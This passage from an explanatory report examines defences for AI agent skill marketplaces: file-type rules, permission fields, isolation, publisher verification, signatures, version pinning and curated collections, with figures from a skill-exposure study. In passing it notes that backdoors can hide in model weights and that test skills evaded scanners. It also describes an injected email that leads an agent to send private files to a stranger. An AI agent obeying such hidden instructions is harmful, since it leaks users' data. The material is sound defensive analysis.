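A safetensors file can also contain a backdoor, since a backdoor consists of ordinary weights.

### Limits on file types in skills

A marketplace can require skills to contain only text, so that a reviewer or scanner can read everything in them. ClawHub used to do this under an earlier version of OpenClaw's *Skill format*, which accepted only text-based files, including scripts, settings files and written instructions. Trail of Bits, whose test skills got past ClawHub's scanners, praised this rule because it thought that excluding compiled programs and archives prevented many attacks without meaningfully limiting what skills could do.

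OpenClaw has since dropped the rule. ClawHub now accepts regular files of any type, up to a total of 50 megabytes per skill. Its scanners receive the complete package, but this does not ensure that they can determine what a compiled program does.

The old rule did prevent honest publishers from including some useful files, such as a Word template with the company's letterhead in a skill that writes business letters. ClawHub could have allowed documents and pictures while still refusing compiled programs. Trail of Bits proposed something stricter for Cisco's scanner, an optional mode that rejects any skill containing files the scanner can't inspect.

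Neither version would have stopped ClawHavoc, because most of its malware was outside the skill packages. No public study compares attacks on ClawHub before and after the change, so the text-only rule is supported only by Trail of Bits' judgement.

### Permissions and isolation

Even a skill written in good faith can cause harm if it has too much access. A skill that sorts email might read a message with hidden instructions, follow them, and send private files to a stranger. A search for malicious authors would miss this skill because its author did nothing wrong.

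Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Maliciousness*, measured intent and access separately for 6,309 skills from SkillsMP and ClawHub in July and August 2026. Their method had three parts:

1. A language model read every file in each skill and listed what the skill could do, such as run commands or use passwords.
2. An agent ran all but three of the skills in isolation. For most of them, another model then examined the record of what had happened.
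3. Each skill received one rating for malicious intent and another for exposure, meaning how much damage its access could lead to, whatever its author intended.

| Exposure | Rated benign | Rated suspicious | Rated malicious | Share rated benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3,658 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Medium | 1,007 | 23 | 0 | 98% |
| High | 745 | 75 | 52 | 85% |
| Critical | 561 | 34 | 154 | 75% |
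| All skills | 5,971 | 132 | 206 | 95% |

Of the 1,621 skills with high or critical exposure, 1,306 (81%) were benign. A marketplace that looks only for bad intent would therefore pass most of the skills that could do serious damage.

The counts of malicious and suspicious skills are less reliable. These skills make up 5.4% of the sample, far more than the 0.1% to 0.3% in the larger studies of malicious skills. About a third of the skills with any sign of a threat were hacking tools, which a marketplace might allow. Language models assigned the ratings, and the researchers had not finished checking the flagged skills by hand. The benign ratings have better support, because reviewers read 140 of those skills in full and found no missed threats. Several of the researchers work at Metano Labs, which owns the study's scanner, so they have an interest in showing that marketplaces need this kind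 of analysis.

Phones and browsers limit excessive access through permissions. An app that hasn't requested camera access can't use the camera. Skills have a similar-looking field, but it lists tools that the agent may use without asking the user first. Leaving a tool off the list doesn't block it.

Few skill authors fill in this field, and most who do get it wrong. Pandey and colleagues found that 770 of the 6,061 skills with a readable description listed any tools. Of those lists, 457 left out something the skill could do, 304 included something it didn't seem to need, which removed a confirmation prompt, and some did both. Only 166 matched the skill. Authors also can't use the field to declare that a skill uses passwords or keys.

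ClawHub partly fills that gap with its own field, where authors list the access keys a skill needs. Its review flags skills that use an unlisted key. This gives users better information, but it doesn't restrict the skill.

If agents enforced permissions, skill authors would probably ask for more access than they need, because a missing permission could stop their skill from working. According to Pandey and colleagues, earlier studies of Android apps, browser extensions and 199,295 Alexa skills all found that developers tended to request too much access. Users also get used to permission warnings and stop reading them, so adding more prompts would help only up to a point.

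A skill that can run commands, as half of those in the study could, can usually read files and use the network as well. For these skills, isolation would protect users better than a detailed list of permissions. The agent could work in a separate environment that contains only the files for the current task, so a malicious skill would find no saved passwords to steal. However, a calendar skill wouldn't work until the user gave it access to the calendar.

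A marketplace can't isolate add-ons on a computer it doesn't control. OpenClaw is better placed than most because it makes the agent as well as running ClawHub.

Any marketplace could at least use a skill's files to work out what the skill can do, and show users a summary before they install it. Pandey and colleagues suggest that an independent assessor could sign this summary for each version, although they haven't built or tested this. They also recommend first reviewing skills with risky combinations of abilities, such as the 397 that could both use credentials and contact the internet. They consider this group small enough to read by hand, but if the same share of ClawHub's 85,130 skills had both abilities, reviewers would have more than 5,000 to read.

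### Verified publishers, signatures and pinned versions

Checking who published an add-on helps against impersonation, as with the fake Qwen2 models and the copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter. OpenClaw ties the names of ClawHub plugins to their publishers' accounts, so a stranger can't release a plugin under OpenClaw's name. ClawHub also stops publishers from tagging their own skills "official", "trusted" or "verified". If somebody has already taken a company's name, the company can claim it with public proof of ownership.

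Plugin developers can also set up "trusted publishing", in which GitHub confirms that a release came from a particular project. The developer then doesn't need to store a long-lived ClawHub access key on GitHub, so attackers have one less key to steal. Trusted publishing doesn't help if attackers take over the GitHub project itself, as happened to 20 projects in the campaign AIR found in November. A verified identity also doesn't show that the publisher is honest or careful.

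An add-on can also change after somebody has approved it, like the cloned skills that Zenity Labs found in August. Users can avoid this by specifying the exact version they want, which is called pinning. GitHub's publishing tool for skills makes pinning easier by having developers give each release a version tag, according to Arch Linux's *gh skill publish*.

Even when a skill is pinned, a new version of other software it fetches could change what the skill does. Pandey and colleagues found 2,871 skills that depended on outside packages or similar components, and 2,830 of them (99%) left at least one unpinned. Requiring authors to pin every component would prevent such changes, but they would then have to publish an update whenever a component needed a security fix. Users who had pinned the skill's old version would go without the fix until they updated too.

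Software can also compare fingerprints to check that a download is the file the marketplace approved. This works only if the installer enforces the check. According to OSV's *GHSA 3vvq q2qc 7rmp*, OpenClaw's installer didn't enforce it for ClawHub plugins until version 2026.4.8.

A digital signature offers stronger protection because the developer creates it with a secret key that the marketplace doesn't have. If an intruder at the marketplace replaced a model and updated its listed fingerprint to match, the fingerprint check would pass but the signature check would fail. Users would still need a reliable way to learn which key belongs to the developer, and a malicious developer could still sign malware.

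### Small curated collections

Trail of Bits advises organisations not to use public skill marketplaces for agents that do sensitive work. It recommends choosing a small set of skills for staff, pinning the versions, and controlling who can add or update skills. Anthropic supports a version of this by letting organisations manage which plugins their members use. Trail of Bits maintains its own public collection, so it is recommending something it also provides, though the collection is open source.

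The reasoning is sound, because an attacker can try repeatedly to get past an automatic scanner but has fewer chances with a person who knows what the organisation needs and can say no. However, Trail of Bits gives no figures on how many malicious skills curated collections let in.

A small collection doesn't guarantee good code. PyTorch Hub has only 26 model repositories, yet an automatic check by Siddiq and colleagues found possible weaknesses in the code of 12 (46%), compared with 7.7% of Hugging Face repositories with custom code. Such warnings usually point to careless programming rather than an attack, and 26 repositories are too few for a firm comparison. Still, the warnings show that reviewers need to examine the code as well as limit the number of entries.

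Popularity is also a poor basis for choosing skills. On SkillsMP, Pandey and colleagues found signs of a threat in 5.8% of the least popular skills and 6.6% of the most popular. On ClawHub, the rate was lower among popular skills, at 2.0% compared with 4.6%. On both sites, popular skills were more likely to have risky levels of access, probably because they do more.

The burden of review would fall mainly on newcomers. If a careful review took 20 minutes, one person would need about 14 years to check all 85,130 skills collected from ClawHub. Checking only the 6,500 or so that draw nearly half the downloads would take a little over a year, not counting updates, but it would leave out most publishers. In the sample from SkillsMP and ClawHub, the typical publisher had just one skill, and a hobbyist with one skill and no reputation may never get a review.

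A marketplace can accept uploads from everybody and still limit which ones agents install by default. ClawHub, for example, could have agents install only reviewed skills unless the user decides otherwise. New authors could still publish in its open catalogue, although fewer people would find their work.

### When someone breaks into the marketplace

Most of these measures make users rely more on the marketplace, because it records who owns each name, stores the approved versions and decides which add-ons to recommend. An intruder who could change those records could reach many people at once.

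Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported a break-in that month in which intruders accessed some internal datasets and several credentials used by its services. The company said it had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces, and that it had checked the software it publishes and found it clean.

When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, it was still working out whether the intruder had reached any customer or partner data, and said it would contact those affected. It advised users to replace their access tokens as a precaution. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the company later identified five affected customer datasets.

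Users who had saved a model's fingerprint before July could check for themselves whether the file had changed. Everyone else had to rely on Hugging Face's investigation.
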